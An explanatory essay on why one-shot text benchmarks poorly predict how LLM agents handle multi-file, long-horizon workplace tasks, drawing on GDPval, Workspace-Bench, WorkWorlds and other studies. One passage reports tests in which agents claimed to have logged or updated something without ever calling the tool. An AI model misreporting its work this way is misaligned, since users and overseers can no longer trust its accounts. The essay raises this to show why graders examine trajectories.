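# Why one-shot text benchmarks fall short of testing LLM agents on multi-file, long-horizon professional workflows

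## What a one-shot benchmark tests and what professional work asks for

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing artificial intelligence systems. Researchers and developers have long tested large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it, usually with one-shot benchmarks that resemble written exams. Each item is a short prompt that contains everything the model needs. The model returns one reply, and a program or a person marks it.

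Companies now give the same models access to a code repository, a shared folder or a set of office applications, and ask them to fix a bug, reconcile two accounts or update a report. The files exist before the request and change during the work, and another person has to be able to use the result. People who choose, deploy or regulate these systems need to know how well an exam-style score predicts performance on such work.

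*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model can do well on a task and still be poor at the phenomenon it represents, so a high score on a one-shot benchmark may not mean that the model can do professional work well.

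### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Researchers use the word "shot" in two ways. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced the MMLU exam, uses it to count worked examples. Its "zero-shot" prompt has only the question, and its "few-shot" prompt puts up to five answered questions first, so "one-shot" would mean one worked example. Elsewhere, "one-shot" means a single attempt without interaction. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, lists as a limitation that its tasks are "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive".

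The single-attempt meaning of "one-shot" is the one that matters for professional work. MMLU is one-shot in this sense even when its prompt includes five worked examples, because the model gets one prompt and gives one reply. GDPval is a borderline case. It includes reference files with the request and requires finished files in return, so it belongs with the supplied-files benchmarks, which provide the few files chosen for the task.

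### One prompt, one reply

HumanEval, a programming test from OpenAI, is a clear example of a one-shot benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 small problems and described them in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. One prompt contains the first line of a Python function named incr_list, a sentence saying that the function returns a list with its elements incremented by 1, and two examples, such as [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the missing body, a single line that adds 1 to every element. Generation stops as soon as the model starts on something else, such as a second function. A program then runs the completed function against unit tests, which check its output against the correct output. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function must pass all of them. Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems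 with one reply each.

MMLU is simpler still, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The test program takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing.

Both tests are now too easy for the best models. *L2MAC* (2023) reported a score of 90.2% on HumanEval for a system built on GPT-4. Several leading models have scored above 90 on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem, called saturation, as the loss of reliable power to tell the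 top models apart, and found a high or very high degree of it in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. Saturation is a separate problem from the one-shot format. Test makers can fix it with a harder exam, but a harder exam still gives the model everything in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues knew that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and they approximated this by drawing many replies to the same prompt and keeping any that passed the tests. With 100 replies per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems. But the model generates each reply independently, without the error messages a programmer would read to fix an earlier attempt.

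### One run of an agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps a memory of the job and controls when the loop stops. The workspace is the set of files, applications and records that the agent works in and can change.

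*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the introductory file of a software project. Before sending the request to the model, the harness adds general instructions, a list of tools the model can call (one of which runs commands on the user's computer), a description of the agent's permissions, and the name of the current folder.

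The model's first response is a tool call rather than a diagram, in this case a request to run the command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then request another action, and the loop continues, for hundreds of calls if needed, until the model writes an ordinary message to the user, for instance that it has added the diagram. The user may reply that something is missing from the diagram, which starts a new turn with the whole history in the prompt.

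The prompt therefore grows with every call. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so past a certain length the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Bolin also points out that the main output of such an agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The closing message only describes that output.

### Reply and run in symbols

A one-shot item needs very little notation. Let x be the prompt, M the model, y the reply and V the checker:

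y = M(x)

score = V(x, y)

Benchmark scores depend on how thorough the checker is. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and almost all pass rates fell, by up to 19.3% for single attempts. Still, the checker can only use the prompt and the reply.

For agents, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of the field, give a formulation with more terms. A task T and a workspace in its starting state E₀ go in. The model M and the harness H together turn them into three things:

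(T, E₀) → (τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

score = V(T, E₀, τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, the record of the agent's actions and the feedback it received. Eₜ is the state of the workspace when it is assessed, including the effects of earlier actions. Oₜ is the outcome, which may be an answer, a document or a changed business record. The survey treats question answering as the minimal case of this scheme, in which the harness only assembles the question and returns the answer, and the workspace is the supplied material, which the system reads but does not change. A one-shot benchmark is thus an agent test in which the trajectory has one step and the workspace ends in the state it started in.

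The additional terms matter in practice because the things they describe can contradict one another. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. Success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports tests in which agents built on leading models claimed to have logged or updated something without ever calling the tool for it. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing software, but this kind of finding is easy to check by looking for the call in the trajectory, which a grader who reads only the final reply does not see.

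A plausible result can come from a faulty process. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026), which tests office work in large collections of files, mentions a plausible summary that relies on an obsolete version of a file. An agent's score also reflects both the model and the harness. The arrow in the formula stands for M and H together, and Anthropic likewise notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model as a unit.

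### A forecast to update

Suppose that an analyst at a subscription business has to update the quarterly revenue forecast. The shared folder contains:

- three versions of the forecast workbook. The first is out of date. The second includes a price correction that the team agreed on. The third has the latest date, but a colleague made it to try out a price rise and never deleted it;
- an email from the head of sales that raises the expected monthly cancellation rate from 2% to 3%;
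- a script that opens the second workbook by its file name and builds the report for management.

An analyst gets a one-line request to update the forecast and send the report. The analyst has to work out which workbook is the live one, find the email and the cell with the cancellation rate, change that cell without disturbing anything else, run the script, and check the report before sending it. If the analyst saved the corrected workbook under a new name, as a tidy worker might, the script would still read the old file and build a report with the old figures, without showing an error message.

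Such tasks come up in real work. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark for finance and accounting, draws on about 15,000 spreadsheet files and 500,000 emails from Enron, the failed energy company. It uses emails that state a business goal and refer to an attached spreadsheet. It also compares successive versions of workbooks to infer what the original analysts were doing. The work identified includes updating assumptions. Human graders fail a run that introduces unintended changes, even if it also makes the requested one.

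Here is the forecast task as a one-shot question:

> A company has 4,000 subscribers who each pay $50 a month. At the end of every month 3% of them cancel, and nobody joins. What is the company's revenue over three months?

The answer is $200,000 + $194,000 + $188,180 = $582,180. At the old rate of 2% it would have been $588,080. The question is a fair one, and a model that gets it wrong should not be let near the forecast. But the rewriting has removed most of the job:

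- The choice among three workbooks. The 4,000 subscribers and the price come with the question.
- The email. Nobody has to notice that an assumption changed, or that an older value is still in use somewhere.
- The edit. The reply overwrites nothing, so no other cell can break.
- The script with its fixed file name, and with it the chance to see a wrong report and correct it.
- The report itself. Management wanted a document, and the question ends with a number.

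Only the arithmetic remains, which the workbook's formulas would have done anyway. GDPval acknowledges a similar limitation. Its prompts give the full context of the task, while in real life it often takes effort to work out the context and what to work on.

### Construct validity and the argument

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues distinguish several aspects of it, including content validity, which is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity, which is whether the score forecasts later performance. A test can have one without the other. A vocabulary quiz covers very little of what lawyers do, yet it might rank law students tolerably well. The subscriber question has poor content validity as a test of the analyst's job, as the list of removed parts shows. Establishing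 its predictive validity would require comparing scores on such questions with results in real folders.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so these figures exclude newer workspace tests such as *Finch*.

The case against relying on one-shot benchmarks for professional work has four premises:

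1. *The material must be found.* Professional tasks begin in a workspace where most files are irrelevant and some are misleading. A one-shot prompt supplies what the task needs.
2. *Actions change the state.* A worker's edits alter the files on which the next steps depend. A single reply alters nothing.
3. *Errors carry over long tasks.* A mistake at one step becomes the input of the next, so success depends on noticing and repairing it in time. An item that ends after one reply does not test this.
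4. *The result must be acceptable.* Someone has to be able to use the deliverable, meaning the finished workbook, patch or report, as it stands. One-shot checkers mostly look for a right answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part.

A high one-shot score therefore does not by itself show that an agent can do multi-file, long-horizon work, where the horizon is how long the work would take a skilled person. The words "by itself" are necessary because all four premises concern content validity, and they could all be true even if one-shot scores predicted success in the workspace very well.

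The first main objection is that one-shot benchmarks do predict how well models handle multi-file, long-horizon work. If the models that lead on these benchmarks also lead on that work, the benchmarks are a cheap and usable proxy, whatever they leave out. Only data on many models can settle this, not a description of what the benchmarks omit.

The other objection is that workspace benchmarks also have serious faults. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, which showed that an agent can fail through no fault of its own when the instructions for a script don't specify a location but the checks require a particular one. In a flight-booking task from another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Akhtar and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that some checks in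 SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairs to real software, reject working solutions. If such faults are common, a narrow exam with a sound checker could be more informative than a workspace benchmark.

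## Four kinds of benchmark between a prompt and a workspace

Most current benchmarks fall between the subscriber question and the analyst's shared folder. The Workspace-Bench paper (Tang et al.) sorts existing tests into four groups by where the agent gets its information and how it interacts with its surroundings. This section uses plainer names for those groups.

HumanEval, MMLU and the newer OneMillion-Bench are prompt-only benchmarks. OneMillion-Bench describes economically important assignments entirely in words. In a supplied-files benchmark such as OfficeQA-Pro, which asks about company documents, the agent can open the documents it is given, calculate with them and write new files, but it has nothing to search for.

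In a tool environment, the agent must use tools to query a database, browse websites or operate a program, but it starts without a body of files. WebArena, for instance, consists of working websites. A persistent workspace starts with files already in it and keeps each change the agent makes until the task ends. Examples are OfficeBench, with its office folders, and TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm.

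| | Prompt only | Supplied files | Tool environment | Persistent workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | One self-contained text | A request and a few chosen files | A request and access to websites, applications or databases | A request and an existing body of files, many of them irrelevant |
| What it can change | Nothing | Its own new files and its copies of the supplied ones | Records, settings or pages, where the tools allow it | Files that later steps depend on |
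| What feedback it gets | None | Output of its own code, images of its own pages | Query results, page contents, error messages | All of these, and the effects of its earlier edits |
| What graders score | The reply | An answer or a finished file | An answer or the final state of an application | Finished files, the final state, sometimes the choice of sources |
| What a high score supports | The model can solve such problems once someone has stated them | The agent can produce such work once someone has gathered the material | The agent can find facts or make changes through these tools | The agent can do such tasks in workspaces like this one |
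| What it leaves open | Whether the model can find material or act on it | Whether the agent would have picked the right files from a full folder | Whether it can cope with related documents and old versions | Whether it can do so elsewhere, or for months on end |

A benchmark can be very hard without requiring the model to take any action, so the four kinds are not ordered by difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, which requires an agent to browse the web, but only 30.7% on GDP.pdf, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long professional documents. In its own version of GDP.pdf, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gives the model no tools and counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. Xu and colleagues mention one item in which a footnote changes which employers belong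 in a ranking.

### Where the division leaks

Some of the placements are doubtful. Tang and colleagues put OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, among the tool environments and record no files for it. But Xu and colleagues describe an OSWorld task in which payment records determine who should get a reminder email, and the scripts that grade OSWorld inspect the resulting files. One WebArena task also involves a file, because the agent plans a museum route and writes it into a project's README.

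The two groups of researchers also disagree about CRMArena-Pro, a test built on customer records. Tang and colleagues class it as a tool environment because they expect a workspace to have folders and files. Xu and colleagues count it as workspace-level work because they accept any set of linked objects, including records and messages. Even by the narrower standard, WorkBench is an odd fit for the workspace group. It consists of five databases stored as spreadsheets, and Tang and colleagues themselves complain that the agent doesn't have to navigate folders.

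The difference between tool environments and workspaces is thus a matter of degree. The distinctions are sharper between models that can act and those that cannot, and between tasks where someone has selected the material beforehand and tasks where the agent must select it. These distinctions apply better to a particular task and harness than to a whole benchmark, which can contain tasks of several kinds. Tang and colleagues also drew up their division to argue for a new benchmark, and only Workspace-Bench has a mark in every column of their comparison table. That is no reason to reject the division, but it explains why the division emphasizes searching through files so heavily.

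### Persistence and openness

Xu and colleagues use two scales instead of categories. Openness is the extent to which the agent must discover the relevant objects, interfaces, rules and people as it works. Persistence is about when the agent may stop. At the low end its responsibility ends at delivery, while at the high end it continues because someone else must approve or contribute something, or because later events can undo the result.

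All four combinations exist:

- A question about a supplied passage is low on both scales.
- Workspace-Bench is high on openness and low on persistence. The agent has to find the relevant files, but its job is over once it hands in the result.
- τ-bench, a customer-service test, is the reverse. The tools, policy and database are fixed in advance, but the agent must wait for the customer's confirmation before it makes certain changes.
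- OSWorld 2.0 is high on both. In one task, new budget limits arrive in a team chat while the agent is filling in a purchase order, and it has to find the entries they affect.

The word "persistent" has two meanings here. In a persistent workspace, files keep their changes from one action to the next. Persistent work remains the agent's responsibility after delivery. Workspace-Bench has a persistent workspace, but the agent isn't responsible for its work after delivering it.

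Persistence also differs from length. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep a service within its operating limits for a quarter. Each weekly check may be short, while a long programming job can end as soon as the agent submits it. The scale is rather coarse. A single confirmation from a customer in τ-bench and the simulated year of business decisions in E-Commerce Bench both count as open responsibility, although they make very different demands on an agent's memory.

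The revenue forecast is high on openness because the analyst has to work out which workbook is live and find the email. Its persistence is low if the job ends when the report goes out, but high if the analyst must keep the forecast correct until the board approves it, even if nothing else about the task changes.

### Three hard cases

LongBench v2 includes multiple-choice questions about repository code. This is close to pasting a whole repository into one long prompt and asking a question about it. The model has to pick out the relevant function from many files, so the task tests part of finding the material. But the model has only the prompt to work with, and cannot run the code, look at anything else or edit a line. A good score is evidence that the model can read code, but does not show whether it can maintain a project.

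A quiz that the agent answers with web search belongs with the tool environments. In some GAIA questions, for example, the agent must find a study online and retrieve a fact from it. The agent works in a loop, reacts to what it finds and has to discover its sources, so openness is high. But it leaves the web unchanged, so Eₜ equals E₀ in the notation of the previous section, and the grader needs only the answer. Such a quiz cannot test whether an agent damages what it edits.

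The third case is a repository with one isolated bug, as in many software benchmarks like SWE-bench. It has all the features of a persistent workspace: existing files, edits that last and tests the agent can run. Yet Tang and colleagues argue that an agent can complete many tasks in workspace benchmarks by working on a single file. If the request also names that file, the agent has very little to search for. The workspace limits what a task can test, but a simple task may use only a small part of it.

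### GDPval: real deliverables, closed assignments

GDPval is harder to place than any of these. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital, weighted by factors such as importance. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work. The published results come from a "gold" subset of 220. The median gold task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

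Each task went through at least three human reviews. One reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. This rule is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes any task that depends on an unattached document or on something only a colleague knows. Tasks also have few reference files. The median is one, and about a third of the tasks need none.

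In a public example on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, the agent must make a stage plan for a touring band. The prompt specifies where the five musicians stand, which microphones and speakers each needs, and how to number the outputs. The agent works from the prompt alone and must produce a one-page PDF with icons for all the equipment, which a venue could use.

The graders are experts in the occupation. They see the request and any reference files, then rank unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Seven models attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, when experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes named itself and other models had recognisable styles.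 Agreement between two experts averaged 71%, so individual verdicts are noisy.

When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's version. Models won most often on tasks that take a human up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

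A model can take several steps to produce a GDPval deliverable, even though the benchmark's makers call it one-shot. The OpenAI models could execute code and search the web. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submission, the share of runs in which it looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The agent can therefore learn from its own files, but it gets no reply from a client and has no folder to search. GDPval also leaves out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

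OpenAI tested how much the full briefing matters by shortening GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shortened prompts no longer said where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or what exact format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This supports the argument that supplied context makes a task easier, but it is weak evidence of how much easier. The experiment covered one model, now old, on an early version of the gold subset, so its win rates don't match the main results. It also removed formatting instructions together with directions to the data, so their effects can't be separated. The model still had the reference files at hand, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could find the relevant ones among thousands.

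Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's original prompts as well specified, meaning the instructions came close to the clarity and detail they expect at work. This is a reasonable defence of GDPval, since many professionals do receive a proper brief, for instance from a client. But the rating covers only the instructions, and a worker with clear instructions may still have to find the files.

Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July 2026 OpenAI's results table for GPT-5.6 had a different measure, an Elo rating from GDPval-AA. This is a version of the test by Artificial Analysis, which gives each model a command line and a web browser and compares the models' deliverables in blind pairs. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected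 share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4% of the time, and the margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the top three are effectively tied. These ratings don't measure how good the work is by a client's standards. Artificial Analysis sets the current scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. The previous version used human professional work as the anchor, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, so the ratings from July and November are not comparable.

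A high GDPval score supports the claim that, given a complete brief and the right files, the model often produces work that experts like as much as a professional's. It doesn't show that an employer would generally accept the model's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees. This result is compatible with high GDPval scores because the tasks and the standard both differ from GDPval's.

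Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object instead to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. This is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of how well AI handles ordinary office jobs. Neither way of choosing fields affects whether the agent has to search.

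Artificial Analysis now reports GDPval-AA outside its main index. The largest part of the index's knowledge-work score comes from AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis says requires models to sort through thousands of messy input files.

### Four labels that come apart

"Multi-file", "long-horizon", "agentic" and "persistent" are separate properties, though descriptions of benchmarks often use the terms together as if one implied the others. The pasted repository is multi-file but not agentic. The web quiz requires an agent, but there are no files to manage. A form that waits for a manager's approval is persistent, even though it may take only a minute to fill in.

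The term "long-horizon" is itself ambiguous. A GDPval task may represent five hours of human work but take an agent relatively few steps. Wang, Han and colleagues use the term in *OdysseyBench* for office tasks in which the agent must find essential information in long histories of earlier interactions. Much of the length is in what the agent has to read, and the actions that follow could be brief.

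Many workspace benchmarks further limit persistence by resetting everything after each task. Workspace-Bench, for example, runs tasks in parallel in isolated copies and restores the workspace automatically. Every task starts from a prepared E₀, whereas in an office the second task starts from the Eₜ that the first one left behind.

Resetting the folder between tasks prevents an agent's early mistakes from making later tasks harder, which would make its score depend on the order of the tasks. But a reset also hides damage that takes time to appear. Suppose an agent saves the corrected forecast under a new name and manually gives the script the new file to produce this quarter's report. The report is right, and a grader who checks only the report passes it. Next quarter, the script opens the old workbook again. If the benchmark has reset the folder in the meantime, it won't record the error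 unless its makers included a check for it. Simulations such as E-Commerce Bench, where one run covers a year of decisions, leave time for such mistakes to affect later work.

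## Finding the right material

The argument's first premise is that finding the right material is part of professional work. It is hard to predict how much a benchmark misses by supplying that material. Agents may search folders so well that handing them the files barely changes their results, or most of their failures may come from the search. Measuring the difference requires giving an agent the same task twice, once with a few chosen files and once with everything an employee could open.

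### One company, two sets of files

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, ran this experiment in PharmaCo, a pharmaceutical company they reconstructed from a real company's donated records. PharmaCo existed before any of its tasks. An agent takes the "seat" of one employee on one date and sees whatever that employee could have seen, most of which is unrelated to the task. Each of the six seats has hundreds of files, and the seats in manufacturing science and quality control have 775.

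Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, based eight tasks on events in the company's history, such as auditing a supplier change and assessing shelf life. The tasks have 72 criteria in total, which test whether the deliverable's content is ready for sign-off. Each expert also picked a set of files for every task, which is how most benchmark makers prepare a task. They could choose existing files but not summarise, rename or rearrange them. Their sets had a median of nine files, or about 1% of the 775.

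Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task eight times, four times with all the files and twice with each expert's set, for a total of 192 runs. The request, the criteria and the computing budget stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria without knowing which files the agent had, and human experts agreed with 93.8% of the 240 verdicts they rechecked. Hua and Lian also searched the trajectories for signs that the agent had read the evidence a criterion depends on. Seeing a file's name in a directory listing did not count as reading it.

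Earlier experiments were similar to this one. SWE-bench compared supplied files with retrieved ones, but did so to test retrieval software. OpenAI's GDPval shortened its prompts but left the reference files in place.

| | Everything the employee could see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
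| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Tool calls before first reaching the evidence | 12.1 | 7.8 |

The agents passed 8.7 percentage points more of the criteria when someone had picked the files for them. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. The interval for evidence access is 10.3 to 24.3 points, so it is clearer that the agents missed material.

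All three agents did better with the picked files, and their overall order stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files and by only 7.7 with the picked ones. A benchmark that supplies the files would have shown little more than half of the difference between these two agents.

### How much of the gap comes from search

The agents might have done worse in the full workspace because they missed evidence, or because the clutter confused them even after they had found it. The raw counts help to separate these explanations. The counts exclude the few cases in which the trajectory does not show whether the agent read the evidence.

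| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| All files, evidence read | 517 | 97 |
| All files, evidence not read | 53 | 175 |
| Picked files, evidence read | 634 | 133 |
| Picked files, evidence not read | 18 | 63 |

Let a be the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, p₁ the pass rate when it did, and p₀ the pass rate when it did not. Then

pass rate = a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₀

With all the files, p₁ was 517 out of 614, or 84.2%, and p₀ was 53 out of 228, or 23.2%. (An agent can pass without the listed evidence because there may be another route to the right answer.) Now suppose that the agents had found the evidence as often as they did with the picked files, and had otherwise worked just as before. This means raising a from 72.9% to 90.4%:

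0.9045 × 0.8420 + 0.0955 × 0.2325 ≈ 0.784

The predicted pass rate is 78.4%, and the actual rate with the picked files was 76.9% in the raw counts, which differ slightly from the model-adjusted rates above. Better access to evidence is therefore enough to explain the whole gap. The extra files don't seem to have lowered the pass rate in any other way, since agents that had read the evidence passed 84.2% of the time with all the files and 82.7% with the picked ones.

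Hua and Lian call the pass rates after finding evidence descriptive only, because the evidence was not assigned at random. If criteria with well-hidden evidence are also harder to satisfy, finding more of that evidence will produce fewer passes than the formula predicts. The actual rate did fall short of the prediction, which suggests this is happening. GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence improved the most, by 22.3 points, but the share of criteria it passed rose by only 6.9 points.

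One task, the validation defence, had the opposite result. The agents read its evidence equally often in both conditions, but passed 65.7% of the criteria with the hand-picked files and 78.7% with all the files. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to understand the evidence. If so, a hand-picked folder can also make a task harder than it is at work.

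### Who picks the files

A benchmark that supplies the files depends on the judgment of whoever picks them, and two competent people may pick differently. Swapping one expert's files for another's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, a third of the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents in the full workspace. Hua and Lian conclude that benchmark makers should report how they selected the files and, where possible, test how much scores change when someone else selects them.

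The recommendation is sensible, but the 6.6 points are weak evidence for it. In three of the eight tasks, the two experts picked exactly the same files. One of these was the shelf-life assessment, where the agents scored 66.7% with the first expert's set and, judging by the combined result, 80.0% with the second's. This 13.3-point difference is the largest for any task, but because the files were identical, it must be due to chance, as each agent ran only twice with each set. If every verdict were an independent draw at the task's average pass rate, chance would produce differences averaging six to seven points. This estimate is rough because verdicts within a run are not independent, but it suggests that the experts' choices had little effect.

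In a more persuasive example, the second expert prepared a task about responding to an authority but left out an excerpt that all 14 criteria depended on. A check before the runs revealed the gap, and the expert added the file. Without that check, the benchmark would have recorded failures that the agents did not cause.

The whole experiment covers one company and eight tasks. Using only the second expert's sets, the advantage over the full workspace is 8.2 points, and the interval includes zero. Nobody else edited the files while an agent was working, although colleagues would in a real workplace. Hua and Lian have not released PharmaCo's files or the raw trajectories, so others cannot repeat the runs exactly.

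The comparison is also narrower than one between a one-shot benchmark and professional work. In both conditions, an agent worked in a loop, opened files, and had to find the relevant passages in them. A one-shot prompt would have removed these steps as well as the choice of files. The 8.7 points therefore measure the effect of picking the files, but not the effect of replacing files and tools with text.

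### The same comparison in data analysis

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in data analysis. It tested seven agent systems, all built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on KramaBench, which has 104 questions from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire research. Each question requires data from a "data lake", a large collection of files in different formats. In one setting the agents had to find the right sources in the whole collection, and in the other they received only those sources.

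Every system scored higher when given the right sources, by 1.3 to 15.0 points and about 6 on average. AutoGen, a system of cooperating agents, gained the most, rising from 37.2% to 52.2%. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues built themselves, gained only 2.4 points, from 72.3% to 74.7%. Before it sees any question, RADAR records what each file contains and how much of the file it has inspected. An agent that searches well may therefore lose little when it has to find the files itself.

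RADAR still failed about a quarter of the test when it had the right sources. Human experts, who had to search the whole collection, scored 76.8%. *SANA* (2026) also suggests that finding the right sources isn't enough. With ideal search help, two small models retrieved more than 95% of the sources they needed, so missing sources can't explain most of their remaining errors. Help with the data analysis raised scores the most, by 24.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 14.5 for GPT-5 mini.

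However, KramaBench may understate the difficulty of search because its questions centre on what to do with the data. It is also getting easier for the best models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of how data agents use the context they receive, reports scores of 82.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.0 for GPT-6 Astra, though it used a different harness from Yan and colleagues.

### Old drafts and linked files

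Workspace-Bench makes the search harder by using far more files. Tang and colleagues built workspaces for five roles at an internet company, such as logistics manager and researcher, containing 20,476 files in total. Software agents first laid out the folders. A crawler then filled them with public documents, and language models wrote emails and meeting notes that refer to these documents. Tang and colleagues deliberately included redundant folders, ambiguous names and obsolete drafts. Human annotators wrote 388 tasks, which need 4.7 files each on average.

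For each task the annotators also drew a dependency graph. Its nodes are the files that the agent must use, and its edges are the links between them, such as a figure in a report that comes from a particular spreadsheet. A judging model reconstructs the agent's own graph from its trajectory and compares the two. If P is the share of the agent's files that belong in the graph and R is the share of the graph's files that the agent used, then the node score is

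F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The edge score works the same way for links, but it can differ from the node score, as the revenue forecast shows. The correct graph has three files (the corrected workbook, the email and the script) and two links: the email supplies the new cancellation rate to the workbook, and the script reads the workbook. Suppose an agent uses the email and the script but picks the workbook with the latest date, which was only a colleague's trial. Two of its three files are right, so P, R and the node F1 are all two thirds. Both of its links go through the wrong workbook, so its edge score is zero.

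Node scores were much higher than edge scores in the tests, so the agents were better at finding relevant files than at working out how the files relate. These scores may be too generous, because the judging model can consult the correct graph for file names and possible links while it reconstructs the agent's graph.

In the latest version of their results, Tang and colleagues report on 28 combinations of seven models and four harnesses, tested on a representative subset of 100 tasks. On average, the combinations satisfied 43.3% of the criteria. The best, GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent harness, satisfied 61.0% but met every criterion in only 16 tasks. None of the seven models is among today's leaders. Twenty human experts satisfied 80.7% of the criteria, but they could use agents as assistants, so unaided professionals might have done better or worse.

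For 15 of the combinations, the average score fell from 55.2% on easy tasks to 47.1% on medium and 38.0% on hard ones. The easy tasks already require searching folders, so that requirement does not explain the drop. The harder tasks add relations between documents, mixed file formats and multiple versions. Not every agent declined, however. GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent scored 59.2% on easy tasks and 60.5% on hard ones.

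About a third of the tasks require the agent to trace a file's versions. Most agents scored lowest on these tasks and on those with mixed formats, but did relatively well at exploring folders. An agent can list every workbook in a folder with one command, but the listing doesn't show which one the team agreed on.

*HippoCamp* (2026), a test on personal file systems, is further evidence that retrieving the right files does not guarantee success. On its profiling tasks, the search-based methods were the best at retrieving the right files but the worst at answering the questions. They collected many candidates but did not select the evidence that mattered.

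### What clutter costs

Searching takes up much of an agent's effort even when it succeeds. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents on four benchmarks used about 43% of their turns to list folders and search for files or text. These turns made up 28% of the cost.

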